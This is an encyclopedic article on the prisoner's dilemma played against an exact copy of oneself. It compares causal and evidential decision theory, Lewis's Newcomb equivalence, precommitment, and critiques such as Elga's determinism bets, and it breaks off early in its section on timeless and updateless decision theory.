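# The prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself: causal decision theory, precommitment, and timeless and updateless decision theory

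## The game against a copy, and what the standard theories say

In the clone prisoner's dilemma, or twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The two cannot communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Philosophers use the case to test theories of rational choice because the two standard theories imply different choices. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, which here means defecting. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act that would be the best news, which here means cooperating.

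Two newer proposals, Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, reach cooperation in a different way. Roughly, the agent chooses as though it were deciding what every instance of its own reasoning will do. Others see no need for a new theory, since a CDT agent that foresees the game can make a binding commitment or rewrite itself before the game begins. How well this works depends on when the agent gets the chance and what commitment or change it makes.

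### The game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the Rand Corporation. Albert Tucker named it and added the story, in which a prosecutor offers each of two isolated prisoners a lighter sentence for confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the general form with four payoffs: the temptation *T* for a player who defects alone, the reward *R* for each when both cooperate, the punishment *P* for each when both defect, and the sucker's payoff *S* for a player who cooperates alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

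Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a paper on how artificial agents should choose, put the copy case in a simple form. Two identical deterministic agents play a single round. Each knows that the other is identical, and they can neither coordinate beforehand nor communicate. The payoffs, with the row player's first, are these:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
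|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A deterministic agent always makes the same choice from the same inputs. Since the two agents are identical and face the same situation, they will make the same choice, so the outcomes where one gets 3 and the other gets 0 will never occur. Either both will get 2 or both will get 1, though neither agent knows at the outset which it will be.

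The payoffs already include everything an agent cares about, and each agent cares only about its own payoff. Sympathy for the copy therefore plays no part, and if cooperation is rational here, it must be rational for a selfish player. The game is played only once, so neither agent can hope to build a reputation or has any reason to fear retaliation.

### Dominance and two kinds of expected utility

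One option strictly dominates another when it leads to a better outcome in every state of the world the agent must consider. If the states are the copy's two possible choices, defection strictly dominates cooperation, because it brings 3 rather than 2 when the copy cooperates and 1 rather than 0 when the copy defects. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player could gain by changing its move alone.

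Dominance is a safe guide only if the choice does not affect how likely each outcome is. In a stock example, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she had better not study. She ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns passing a utility of 1 with study and 5 without, and failing −8 with study and −2 without. Not studying therefore has the higher utility whether she passes or fails. But if she is 90 per cent confident of passing when she studies and 20 per cent when she does not, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6.

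The states must therefore be independent of the acts, but the two theories require different kinds of independence. EDT requires probabilistic independence, which means that learning one would not change the agent's confidence in the other. CDT requires causal independence, which means that neither influences the other. In the student's case both conditions fail, so the theories agree. Against a copy, only probabilistic independence fails, because the agent's choice is conclusive evidence of the copy's choice but does not influence it.

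EDT allows for the dependence by letting the probability of each state vary with the act. The evidential expected utility of an act *A* is

EU(*A*) = Σ P(*Sᵢ* | *A*) × U(*A* & *Sᵢ*),

where the *Sᵢ* are the states, U is the value of an act and a state together, and P(*Sᵢ* | *A*) is the probability of the state conditional on the act. Causal decision theorists have several formulas, which agree in ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* includes one from the philosopher David Lewis:

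EU(*A*) = Σ P(*Kᵢ*) × U(*A* & *Kᵢ*).

Each *Kᵢ* is a "dependency hypothesis", a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The agent assigns these hypotheses the same probabilities whichever act it considers, so evidence that an act would give about things the agent cannot influence does not affect the sum.

In the copy game there are two dependency hypotheses to consider: the copy cooperates whatever the agent does, or the copy defects whatever the agent does. Let *p* be the probability of the first. Then a CDT agent computes

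- cooperate: 2*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 2*p*
- defect: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

Defection beats cooperation by 1 for every value of *p*. Soares and Fallenstein describe the same step with a causal diagram that has one node for the agent's act and another for the copy's. To evaluate an act, one removes the arrows into the agent's node, sets the node to "cooperate" or "defect", and follows the remaining arrows forward. No arrow runs between the two players' nodes, so the probability of the copy's act doesn't change.

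The CDT agent defects whatever the value of *p*, but *p* affects the payoff it expects. At *p* = ½ it expects 2 from defecting but will get 1. An agent that knows it follows CDT and that its opponent is an exact copy should set *p* to 0. It then expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it defects and correctly predicts its payoff.

For EDT the relevant probabilities are conditional. Given that the agent cooperates, the copy certainly cooperates, and given that the agent defects, the copy certainly defects. The sums reduce to

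- cooperate: 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2
- defect: 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1

and the agent cooperates. There is a technical catch. A conditional probability P(*S* | *A*) is the probability of *S* and *A* together divided by the probability of *A*, and nobody can divide by zero. A deterministic agent that already knew for certain it would cooperate could not work out the second line at all. The EDT calculation needs an agent that is still at least a little unsure of its own choice.

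Dominance does not settle the matter under EDT because the probability of the copy's choice shifts with the agent's act, so that choice is not an admissible state. Suppose the agent instead sorts the possibilities by whether the copy matches it. If they match, cooperating brings 2 and defecting 1; if they differ, cooperating brings 0 and defecting 3. Neither act dominates, and because a match is certain whatever the agent does, cooperating is better. A causal decision theorist will reject this division. With the copy's move held fixed, the agent's move determines whether the two match, so a match is something the agent causes and cannot serve as a background state.

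According to the textbook chapter, the causal objection to EDT is that it confuses good news with good outcomes. An agent that finds itself cooperating learns that its copy is cooperating too, which is good news. On the causal view this is no reason to cooperate, because the agent's act does nothing to make the copy cooperate. The reply that cooperators still end up with more begins the dispute over whether defection is a fault in CDT.

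### Two Newcomb problems side by side

The copy game has the same structure as a more famous puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already filled the opaque box if it foresaw one-boxing and left it empty if it foresaw two-boxing. Two-boxing dominates because it yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. Suppose an EDT agent is 95 per cent confident that the opaque box holds the million if it one-boxes, and 5 per cent confident if it two-boxes. It values one-boxing at $950,000 and two-boxing at $51,000, so it takes only the opaque box.

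That the two puzzles are related was already common knowledge when Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that they are a single problem, with one Newcomb problem for each prisoner. He begins by changing the trappings. Two separated prisoners each have a transparent box with a thousand dollars in reach. To take it is to "rat". If a prisoner declines, he gets nothing for declining, but his partner receives a million. Both ratting gives $1,000 each, both declining $1,000,000 each; a lone ratter gets $1,001,000 and his partner nothing. The order of the payoffs is that of any prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner's situation then comes down to three conditions:

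1. I am offered a thousand, to take or leave.
2. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now has any effect on whether I get it.
3. I get the million if and only if you do not take your thousand.

Newcomb's problem shares the first two clauses, but its third is that I get the million if and only if someone predicts that I do not take my thousand. Lewis makes the two problems match by removing from this third clause whatever makes no difference to the chooser.

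The prediction need not come before the choice. Putting it in the past only guarantees that the choice cannot affect it, and a simultaneous or later prediction would do as well if the choice could not affect that either. Nor does anyone have to make a prediction. It is enough that the million depends on the outcome of some process from which one *could* predict the choice, and a machine could run that process. The best process of this kind is a simulation, which puts a replica of me in a replica of my situation and shows whether it takes its thousand. The replica may be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer, so long as its workings correspond to mine in the relevant respects. The most readily available replica is another person in the same situation, such as my fellow prisoner. When the fellow prisoner serves as the replica, the Newcomb clause becomes the third condition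 of the prisoner's dilemma.

A fellow prisoner is usually a poor replica, so Lewis's argument must show that a poor replica is good enough. Let *a* be my confidence that my partner's choice matches mine if I take the thousand, and *b* my confidence that it matches if I decline. Measured in millions, with *r* for the value of the thousand, taking it has an evidential expected utility of *r* + (1 − *a*) and declining it has *b*. Declining is better when *a* + *b* > 1 + *r*, that is, when the average of *a* and *b* exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. With *r* at one thousandth, the threshold is 0.5005, so evidential and causal decision theory disagree even if my partner's choice matches mine only slightly more reliably than a coin toss would.

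The payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 fit Lewis's scheme exactly. Defecting adds one unit whatever the other player does, like the thousand in Newcomb's problem, and the other player's cooperation adds two, like the million. The ratio *r* is therefore one half and the reliability threshold is 0.75. The threshold matters for imperfect copies, but an exact copy has a reliability of 1, well above it. The clone prisoner's dilemma is thus Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and an argument about one should apply to the other.

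Lewis had no doubt that he should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and rat in the prisoner's dilemma, "no matter how much alike the two partners may be". He reasoned that his partner's choice would be the same whether he ratted or not. In a later paper, he called the noncausal theory's advice in such cases "an irrational policy of managing the news". He also argued that, because the two problems are the same, people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too outlandish to teach anything must reckon with prisoners' dilemmas, which are common.

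Some philosophers have disputed Lewis's claim that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. Howard Sobel objected that I may be nearly certain, for reasons unrelated to any likeness between us, that my partner will choose as I do, and then my choice is no evidence of his. José Luis Bermúdez argued that players who are confident their choices will match cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which they differ, and so are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Defenders of Lewis answer that he relies on similarity of reasoning and requires very little of it. Sobel's objection does not apply to exact copies, since he allows that psychological twins face both a prisoner's dilemma and a Newcomb problem. Bermúdez's objection does apply to them, but it mainly concerns what to call the game, because the CDT agent still weighs all four outcomes and the EDT agent still gives no weight to the two in which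 the choices differ.

### Before the copying, after it, and in the game

So far the agent has acted only once, when it makes its move. A self-modifying agent may have earlier opportunities to act, which Soares and Fallenstein lay out on a timeline. The agent first has a chance to change itself while it is still alone. Then someone copies it, each of the two agents has a chance to change itself, and they play.

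According to CDT, what the agent can affect depends on when it acts. If the agent changes itself before the copying, the copy inherits the change, which is then an ordinary cause of what the copy later does. If it changes itself after the copying but before the game, the change affects only the agent itself. During the game, the agent can affect only its own move, and the comparison of 2*p* with 2*p* + 1 applies.

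How an agent uses an early opportunity matters as much as when it comes, because the agent can either bind itself or only make a resolution. Binding, or precommitment, is an earlier act that fixes a later one, so the agent has nothing left to decide. A guest binds herself not to drive home from a party if, at the start, she gives her car keys to a friend who then leaves with them. A resolution is a plan that the later self can abandon. Someone who decides at night to go running at six can still choose to stay in bed when six comes.

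Self-modification goes further than binding a single act, because the agent rewrites its own decision procedure. People can do this only slowly and in part, as when a man with a temper trains himself over some months until insults no longer provoke him to answer. This changes how he will respond even to insults he never foresaw, which an arrangement about one particular quarrel could not do. A program that can edit its own code could make the same kind of change at once. Self-modification is the most general form of precommitment because an agent can use it either to fix one move in one game or to replace the rule it uses to choose every move.

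Cultivating a disposition is a borderline case of precommitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory describes a person who expects to face Newcomb's problem and cultivates a disposition to one-box. The disposition later prompts her to take one box, but she still does so freely. A causal decision theorist can call the cultivation rational and the one-boxing irrational, because they are separate acts, done at different times and with different effects. However firm her disposition, she could still have taken both boxes, so she has not bound herself in the strict sense.

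A CDT agent cannot get itself to cooperate with its copy merely by resolving to. Suppose the agent resolves to cooperate before it is copied, so that the copy inherits the resolution. When they play, both still use CDT and are still free to choose. Each calculates that defecting gains it one extra unit, whatever the other has resolved, so both defect.

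## The argument against causal decision theory, and the replies

Critics of CDT see its followers' low payoffs against their own copies as a sign that something is wrong with the theory. Their argument has four premises:

1. The copies' acts must match.
2. CDT tells each copy to defect.
3. So followers of CDT get 1 each, where cooperators in the same situation get 2 each.
4. A theory is defective if its followers predictably do worse when a better choice is open to them.

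Critics conclude that CDT is defective. Its defenders mostly accept that the acts match and that CDT recommends defection, but they disagree with the critics over the phrases "in the same situation" and "open to them".

### What follows from a perfect match

Premise 1 comes straight from the description of the game, but people disagree about what the agent may conclude from it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a deterministic software agent that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy it, move the copy far away, and show both the same simulated room with a whiteboard and some markers. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Whatever the agent writes on its whiteboard will also appear on the copy's, even if the rooms are so far apart that light could not cross between them in time. If someone offers the agent ten million dollars to make the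 two boards differ, it will fail, because any trick that occurs to it will also occur to the copy. Tossing a simulated coin won't help, since it will land the same way in both rooms. Carlsmith concludes that the agent controls what its copy does, though not by causing it. An agent that asks what it would gain by defecting while the copy cooperates is considering something that cannot happen.

The philosopher John Leslie reached a similar view thirty years earlier, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991). He imagines walking up to what looks like a mirror, pushing against it, and feeling flesh. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and the flesh belongs to his double. If he kills a bird with a stone, his double kills another. Leslie grants that he does not cause the second death, since his double throws the second stone, but he can ensure it by throwing his own. He calls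 this "quasi-causing" and holds that it guarantees results just as well as causing does. He also thinks it is more than a matter of evidence, because if he were to throw, his double would throw too.

Leslie uses this to explain what is wrong with the dominance argument for defecting. Suppose a player faces an actor who tries to imitate his every move. The player could still draw a table of the four outcomes, see that defecting gives him a better outcome in each column, and defect. That would be a mistake, because the actor will probably copy him. According to Leslie, the player makes the same mistake against a replica, since in both cases he relies on the table and so treats the two choices as disconnected.

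A causal decision theorist agrees about the actor, but only because the player's move causes the actor's. The comparison helps Leslie only if ensuring something without causing it should count the same way as causing it, and that is the point in dispute. Leslie himself points out that quasi-causing, unlike causing, runs both ways. If I quasi-cause my double to throw, my double also quasi-causes me to throw.

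Lewis gives a more exact reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), where he distinguishes "backtracking" conditionals from normal ones and says that only the normal ones persuade him. "If I threw, my double would throw" seems true on a backtracking reading, in which we reason back from my throwing to an earlier state of the universe that would have led to it, and then forward again to the double. On the normal reading, we keep the double as he is and change only my act. Lewis can therefore accept everything Carlsmith and Leslie say about the match without accepting that it gives anyone a reason to cooperate.

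### Whether a deterministic agent has a second option

Someone might object that premise 1 proves too much. If the agent's program will in fact output "defect", then mutual cooperation is just as impossible as defecting against a cooperator. A critic who rules out as impossible the outcomes in which the copies differ should apparently rule out mutual cooperation too, which leaves only mutual defection and nothing to choose.

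Carlsmith answers as a compatibilist, someone who thinks an agent can choose freely even if earlier events settle its choice. The agent does not yet know its program's output, and its deliberation produces that output. One can add that the two kinds of impossibility differ. If the agent's reasoning had led to cooperation, both copies would have cooperated, but no reasoning would have led the copies to choose differently from each other.

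The objection does not help CDT. In *Functional Decision Theory*, which sets out their successor to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out that a deterministic CDT agent can also take only one act. It still compares imagined worlds in which it takes different ones. If that is legitimate, they see no problem with imagining worlds in which the agent's decision procedure has a different output.

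In *Causal decision theory and determinism*, Alexander Pruss (2010) raises a worse problem for CDT. Suppose CDT compares two acts by their expected value given *K*, a full account of everything causally upstream of the choice. In a deterministic world, *K* already determines which act the agent will take, so the other act is impossible given *K* and its expected value is undefined.

A causal decision theorist can avoid this by using less detailed hypotheses, such as "the copy cooperates whatever I do". But an agent that is certain the copy's choice will match its own still gives zero probability to defecting while the copy cooperates. To calculate the value of defecting, CDT combines this hypothesis with defection, even though the agent is certain the two will not occur together.

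### Strangers who reason alike

Some writers have tried to show that players will choose alike just because they are rational, without assuming that they are copies. In a 1983 *Scientific American* column, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called a player "superrational" if it is rational and takes into account that the other players are superrational too. Two such players will find the same answer to the same problem, so each needs to compare only the outcomes in which both use the same strategy. In the game where mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 1, both cooperate.

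Superrational players share a strategy, which may involve chance. Suppose each player gets $100 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, but a lone defector gets $1,000,000 and the other player gets nothing. Their best shared strategy is to defect with a probability just under one half, in the hope that exactly one of them does. This would not work for exact copies in identical simulated rooms, because their random devices would give the same results.

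*Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online forum post, extends the argument to any two players who are fully rational, self-interested and well informed. I would have just as much reason to cooperate with a copy of me if it had different hair or liked different food, because all that matters is that we decide about prisoner's dilemmas in the same way. On this view, two rational players also decide about them in the same way.

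The game theorist Ken Binmore calls this sort of reasoning the fallacy of the twins. Two rational players of a symmetrical game may well choose alike, but only because each has separately worked out which choice is rational. If that choice is defection, both defect. A player who then considers cooperating has no reason to think the other would abandon the rational choice too.

This is a serious objection to Hofstadter's argument. Two rational strangers are similar only in that both choose rationally, so they cannot infer from their similarity what would happen if one of them did not. But exact copies make the same choice whether they reason well or badly, and even when they act on a whim.

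### Betting on the past and on the laws of nature

Under CDT, an agent should treat whatever it cannot influence as fixed. Determinism makes this rule hard to follow, even when there is no copy. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* has a simple example. You may take a red voucher or a blue one. Carol will pay $10 for any voucher if you took the blue one and $1 if you did not, and she adds $5 for a red voucher. Blue brings $10 and red brings $6, so everyone takes blue.

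Now Dave replaces Carol. He works out which voucher the state of the universe 24 hours ago would cause you to take. He pays $10 if the answer is blue and $1 if it is red, and again adds $5 if you take red. In a deterministic world, you still get $10 for taking blue and $6 for taking red. But you cannot influence the state of the universe yesterday, so under CDT you should take red.

A causal decision theorist may accept this, as he accepts defection. The deeper difficulty is that we cannot influence the laws of nature either. Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism* why CDT cannot hold fixed everything we cannot influence. If the laws are deterministic, then the laws and the distant past together entail what we will do, so holding both fixed rules out any other act.

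Arif Ahmed turned this into a pair of bets against CDT. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) gives a short proof that covers a wide class of theories. In both of Elga's problems, you either raise your hand or keep it down. Let *D* be the proposition that a particular set of deterministic laws is true, which you think is more likely than not.

In "Betting on the laws", you endorse *D* by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down. You care only about being right. It seems obvious that you should raise your hand.

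In "Newcomb on the past", you care instead about *H*, the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with *D*, entails that you raise your hand. The truth of *H* is worth a large amount *M* to you, and keeping your hand down is worth a small amount *T*. You have no influence over the world of 1900, so keeping your hand down brings you an extra *T* whether or not *H* is true. The reasoning that favours two-boxing therefore favours keeping your hand down.

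Elga proves that no theory of a very common form can give both verdicts. On such a theory, the value of an act is an average of the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that you do the act. Lewis's version of CDT has this form, and so does EDT. The theories differ only in how they do the supposing. Here are the probabilities, with letters for the unknown values:

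| | *H* and *D* | *H*, not *D* | not *H*, not *D* | *D*, not *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suppose you raise your hand** | *a* | *b* | *c* | 0 |
| **Suppose you keep it down** | 0 | *d* | *f* | *e* |

The zeros are there because, if *D* is true, you raise your hand exactly when *H* is true. Each row adds up to 1.

If raising your hand is better in "Betting on the laws", then *a* > *d* + *f*. If keeping it down is better in "Newcomb on the past", then *M*(*a* + *b*) < *Md* + *T*. This must hold however small *T* is compared with *M*, so *a* + *b* cannot exceed *d*. Then *a* is at most *d*, which contradicts *a* > *d* + *f*, so no probabilities satisfy both conditions.

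A defender of EDT gives up the verdict about the past, as one would expect. A causal decision theorist's options are less attractive. He can say that we influence the laws, or that the past would have been different had we acted differently. He can also deny that both cases are real decisions, or look for a different kind of theory. *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* (McNamara 2024) traces the trouble to the standard theory of counterfactuals. According to that theory, if anything in a deterministic world were different now, either the laws would be broken or the distant past would be different.

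Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts Elga's proof but denies that an agent must use the same probabilities in both problems, since those probabilities can change as the agent deliberates. An agent leaning towards an act becomes more confident that it will perform the act, and so more confident that an accurate predictor foresaw this. Fusco treats the laws of nature as such a predictor.

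She illustrates the effect with an agent in Hoboken, New Jersey, that can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that it would go. An agent that is 75 per cent confident that she predicted it would stay puts the causal value of staying at $7.50 and of going at $3.75. But if it sets off for Secaucus and becomes certain that it will arrive, it also becomes certain that $15 is waiting there, so either choice can look right by the time the agent makes it.

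In Elga's two problems the agent begins with the same probabilities but faces different prizes. It can lean towards raising its hand in the bet on the laws and grow more confident of *H*, while in the bet on the past it leans the other way and grows less confident of *H*. Its probabilities therefore differ by the time it acts, so the contradiction does not arise. If someone offers both bets at once, on a single raising of the hand, Fusco adds up the prizes. The agent then faces a trade-off between the two bets, and keeping the hand down dominates only if *T* is worth more than the prize for being right about the laws.

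Fusco's reply may save CDT from inconsistency, but it does not lead a CDT agent to cooperate with its copy. If the agent leans towards cooperating, it grows more confident that its copy will cooperate too. Once it is certain of this, it values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 3, so it goes back to defecting. Its probabilities change as it deliberates, but it always values defecting at 1 more than cooperating.

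James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, has a different response to Ahmed, which Fusco also discusses. Joyce argues that if *D* is true, one of your two apparent options is physically impossible, so you are not really facing a decision. You can therefore choose as if *D* were false, and then the dominance argument applies. In the copy game, this would mean choosing on the basis of the small chance that the copying had failed. Leslie had already objected to letting such a chance decide the matter, because the replica is far more likely to be faithful, in which case the two can only act alike.

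### Whether CDT could recommend cooperation after all

For a selfish agent with the stated payoffs, premise 2 is a matter of calculation. Those who resist it usually say that the copy is me, or that I cannot tell which of the two I am.

This idea has some force in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor works by simulating me, I think I am equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, and I care only about the real person's money. If I am the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the $1,000,000. If I am the real person, taking one box loses $1,000. By ordinary causal reasoning, one-boxing is therefore better by $499,500 on average. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, among others, has suggested a defence of this sort.

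Carlsmith thinks this reply fails in general, because it depends on the simulation caring about the real person. A simulation that cares only about itself, and expects to be switched off in a moment, gains nothing by one-boxing, and the real person still gains a thousand by taking both boxes. In the copy game, each player likewise cares only about itself. I may not know which copy I am, but either way I can't causally affect the other's move, and defecting gets me one extra unit.

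Carlsmith also changes the case so that each player knows which of the two it is. For example, one has a blue hat and the other a red one, or the copying has changed what one of them wants. He thinks they should still cooperate if their choices match closely enough. Their reason can't be uncertainty about which player they are, because they already know.

A stronger claim is that both copies are literally me, so I receive both payoffs. I then get 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. Cooperating brings one unit more whatever the other body does, so a CDT agent will cooperate. But adding the payoffs removes the dilemma. An agent that cares equally about both players would cooperate with a stranger for the same reason.

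### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Premise 3 compares what the followers of two theories receive. One-boxers have long made the same comparison in Newcomb's problem, where they usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. They taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they're so clever.

Lewis gave the causalist's answer in "Why Ain'cha Rich?". Two-boxers never had the chance to take a million, since there was no million in the box when they chose. In his words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He was following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early causal decision theorists, who had concluded that a good enough predictor who rewards irrational behaviour will make irrational people rich.

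The same answer applies to the copy game, as the payoffs open to each kind of agent make clear:

| | If it cooperates | If it defects | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT agent, whose copy defects** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Cooperator, whose copy cooperates** | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Given what its copy does, the CDT agent gets the most it can. The cooperator ends up richer because its copy cooperates, but on the causalist's view it wastes part of that advantage, since it could have had one unit more by defecting. So premise 3 is arithmetically correct, but the two agents were not in the same situation.

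The critic will say that this describes the situation too late, after the agents have reasoned. Before then, both agents have the same payoffs, the same information, and an exact copy for an opponent. The copy's move comes from the reasoning we are trying to assess, so it is not a matter of luck like the weather. If the agent had reasoned its way to cooperation, it would have been in the better row of the table.

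Causal decision theorists do not think that this makes cooperation a better choice. Joyce, as Yudkowsky and Soares report his view, compares one-boxing to giving up smoking in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Giving up would be a sign of good health but would not improve it. On this view, one-boxing likewise does not fill the box, and we should not think less of an agent because it meets a predictor who penalises people for being rational.

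Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the two cases differ because the predictor acts on a model of how the agent reasons, and the lesion does not. They note that even a CDT agent treats the cases differently in advance, since it would choose to bind itself to one-box but would see no point in binding itself not to smoke. A copy is like the predictor in this respect, and it matches the agent's reasoning more closely than any model could because it runs that same reasoning.

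### Lewis's standoff

Lewis tried to prove that a determined predictor could penalise any kind of rationality, but found that this was false. He therefore does not claim that everybody should accept his answer, whichever theory they hold.

No predictor could keep a promise to leave a million for anyone who makes the choice that is irrational according to EDT. If that choice were taking one box, one-boxers could expect a million. EDT recommends whichever act goes with the best expected outcome, so it would then recommend taking one box. The same reasoning rules out taking both boxes. Nor could the two choices be tied, because then neither would be irrational, the predictor would never leave the million, and taking both boxes would be better by a thousand.

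A follower of EDT cannot expect, when choosing, that the choice he considers irrational will bring greater riches, because that expectation would make that choice rational by his standard. A follower of CDT can expect the irrational choice to bring greater riches without contradicting himself. Lewis concluded that each side could consistently keep its view, and he called this "a standoff".

Against an exact copy, EDT compares the two outcomes in which the copies act alike and picks the better one. Whatever the payoffs, its followers therefore never expect to do worse than agents who choose the other act against their own copies. CDT's followers sometimes do expect this, but that difference can't convince a causal decision theorist, who does not accept that an agent should choose between those two outcomes.

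### Fairness

The charge that these problems reward irrationality would be more convincing with a test for which problems do. Some clearly do. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to take whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A mind reader could give a fortune to everyone who follows this rule and fine everyone else, but nobody would consider that a reason to adopt the rule.

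Yudkowsky and Soares grant that any theory can lose if someone sets out to punish its followers, but they say that Newcomb's problem doesn't do this. Its predictor responds only to the act it predicts, however the agent reaches her decision. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whether because of a theory, a habit or a superstition. They call a problem fair, informally, when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. They claim that a good theory should do at least as well as its rivals in fair problems.

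Is the copy game fair in this sense? No one in it hands out rewards, and two copies that cooperate get 2 each, whatever made them cooperate. But agents with different decision procedures face different opponents, because each plays against a copy of itself. If they all faced the same opponent, the ranking would reverse, and a CDT agent would do better than an unconditional cooperator. Against a copy of the CDT agent, which defects, the CDT agent gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Against a copy of the cooperator, the CDT agent gets 3 and the cooperator gets 2.

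Yudkowsky and Soares admit a closely related difficulty. A game could punish anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows their theory. Fiona would always lose, while others may win. This seems unfair to her, and they suggest instead asking how each agent would do against a copy of itself. But they do not know how to translate games this way in general, or whether such a translation always exists.

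For the clone prisoner's dilemma the translation is simple, since the description of the game already includes the phrase "a copy of oneself". This gives the critic a reasonable case for calling the game fair. But he still lacks a general test of fairness, and without one he cannot show that premise 4 is safe when restricted to fair problems. The causalist's reply also has a gap. To say that the game rewards irrationality, he must already have established that cooperation is irrational, and his reason for thinking so is CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the charge can explain why a theory we already know to be bad does well in some odd case, but can't establish that the theory is bad.

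### Two standards of success

Lewis, Gibbard and Harper, and Joyce can all accept premise 4 if "open" means causally open. A theory would be defective if it told agents to pass up something they could have brought about. They deny that a CDT agent does this, because the agent could not have brought about a payoff of 2 when its copy was defecting. Carlsmith, Leslie, and Yudkowsky and Soares count mutual cooperation as open because the agent would have got 2 if it had decided to cooperate. If "open" is used in that sense, a causalist would reject premise 4.

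Each side therefore measures success against a different alternative. The causalist asks how much the agent would have got from another act if its copy's act had stayed the same, while the critic asks how much it would have got if its reasoning had come out differently, which would have changed both acts. Carlsmith does not think it matters much which of these deserves to be called "rational". He allows that even "winning" is ambiguous, since a CDT agent with only 0 and 1 to choose from does win by taking 1. He is moved more by the fact that an agent deciding what to do will end up with more if it cooperates.

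The critics have some evidence that the causal comparison can mislead an agent about its own prospects. Yudkowsky and Soares, following an argument by Ahmed, describe a man in Damascus who learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death predicts perfectly and will be waiting wherever he goes. Suppose a CDT agent in this position settles at about 50 per cent confidence that it will stay. It is then also about 50 per cent confident that Death will be in Damascus, so it values staying as if this gave it an even chance of survival.

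Someone now offers the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot predict how the coin will land, so choosing by it would give the agent an even chance of survival, which the agent values at $1,000,000. But the agent calculates that it already has an even chance, so it declines the offer, even though it knows that it is certain to die without the coin.

The reply that other agents had better options fails here, because this agent was offered the coin. Still, the story is weaker evidence about the copy game than it may seem. In Damascus, CDT gives no stable advice, because each choice looks worse as the agent becomes more confident of making it. A causal decision theorist could try to repair the theory for such cases and still defect against copies, where defecting is better by 1 however likely the copy is to cooperate. A CDT agent that expects its copy to defect also correctly predicts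 what it will get from defecting.

Carlsmith takes two further thought experiments from the computer scientist Gary Drescher, both originally about Newcomb's problem. In one, a friend can see inside the opaque box and will advise taking both boxes whatever she sees. Likewise, a friend who could see the copy's move would always advise defecting. But if she gave that advice, the agent would have heard something its copy had not, and the two might no longer match. If she kept quiet, she would know from the copy's move what the agent was about to do.

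In the other thought experiment, the agent first practises against its copy with play money. It can play as often as it likes and choose for any reason or none. It gets 2 whenever it cooperates and 1 whenever it defects. After a thousand rounds, it plays once for real money. Carlsmith thinks the choice is obvious by then. A causal decision theorist will reply that he never doubted that the copies always match, and that the thousand rounds show nothing more.

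## How timeless and updateless decision theory reach cooperation

If two copies' choices can only change together, an agent needs a way to account for this when it decides. Under timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent considers each possible output of the computation it is running and works out what would follow if the computation gave that output everywhere it runs.

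Both theories took shape on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky had mentioned TDT there without explaining it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai wrote that he saw little hope of an explanation soon, so he had put together his own theory from ideas on the forum. Yudkowsky soon posted a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and followed it with a long paper, *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010).

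### Two calculators

Yudkowsky begins with machines that make no choices. One calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both, transistor by transistor. You know the answer is either 669186 or 669168, but you have not worked out which. No signal can pass between the calculators in time, yet you expect the same number on both screens.

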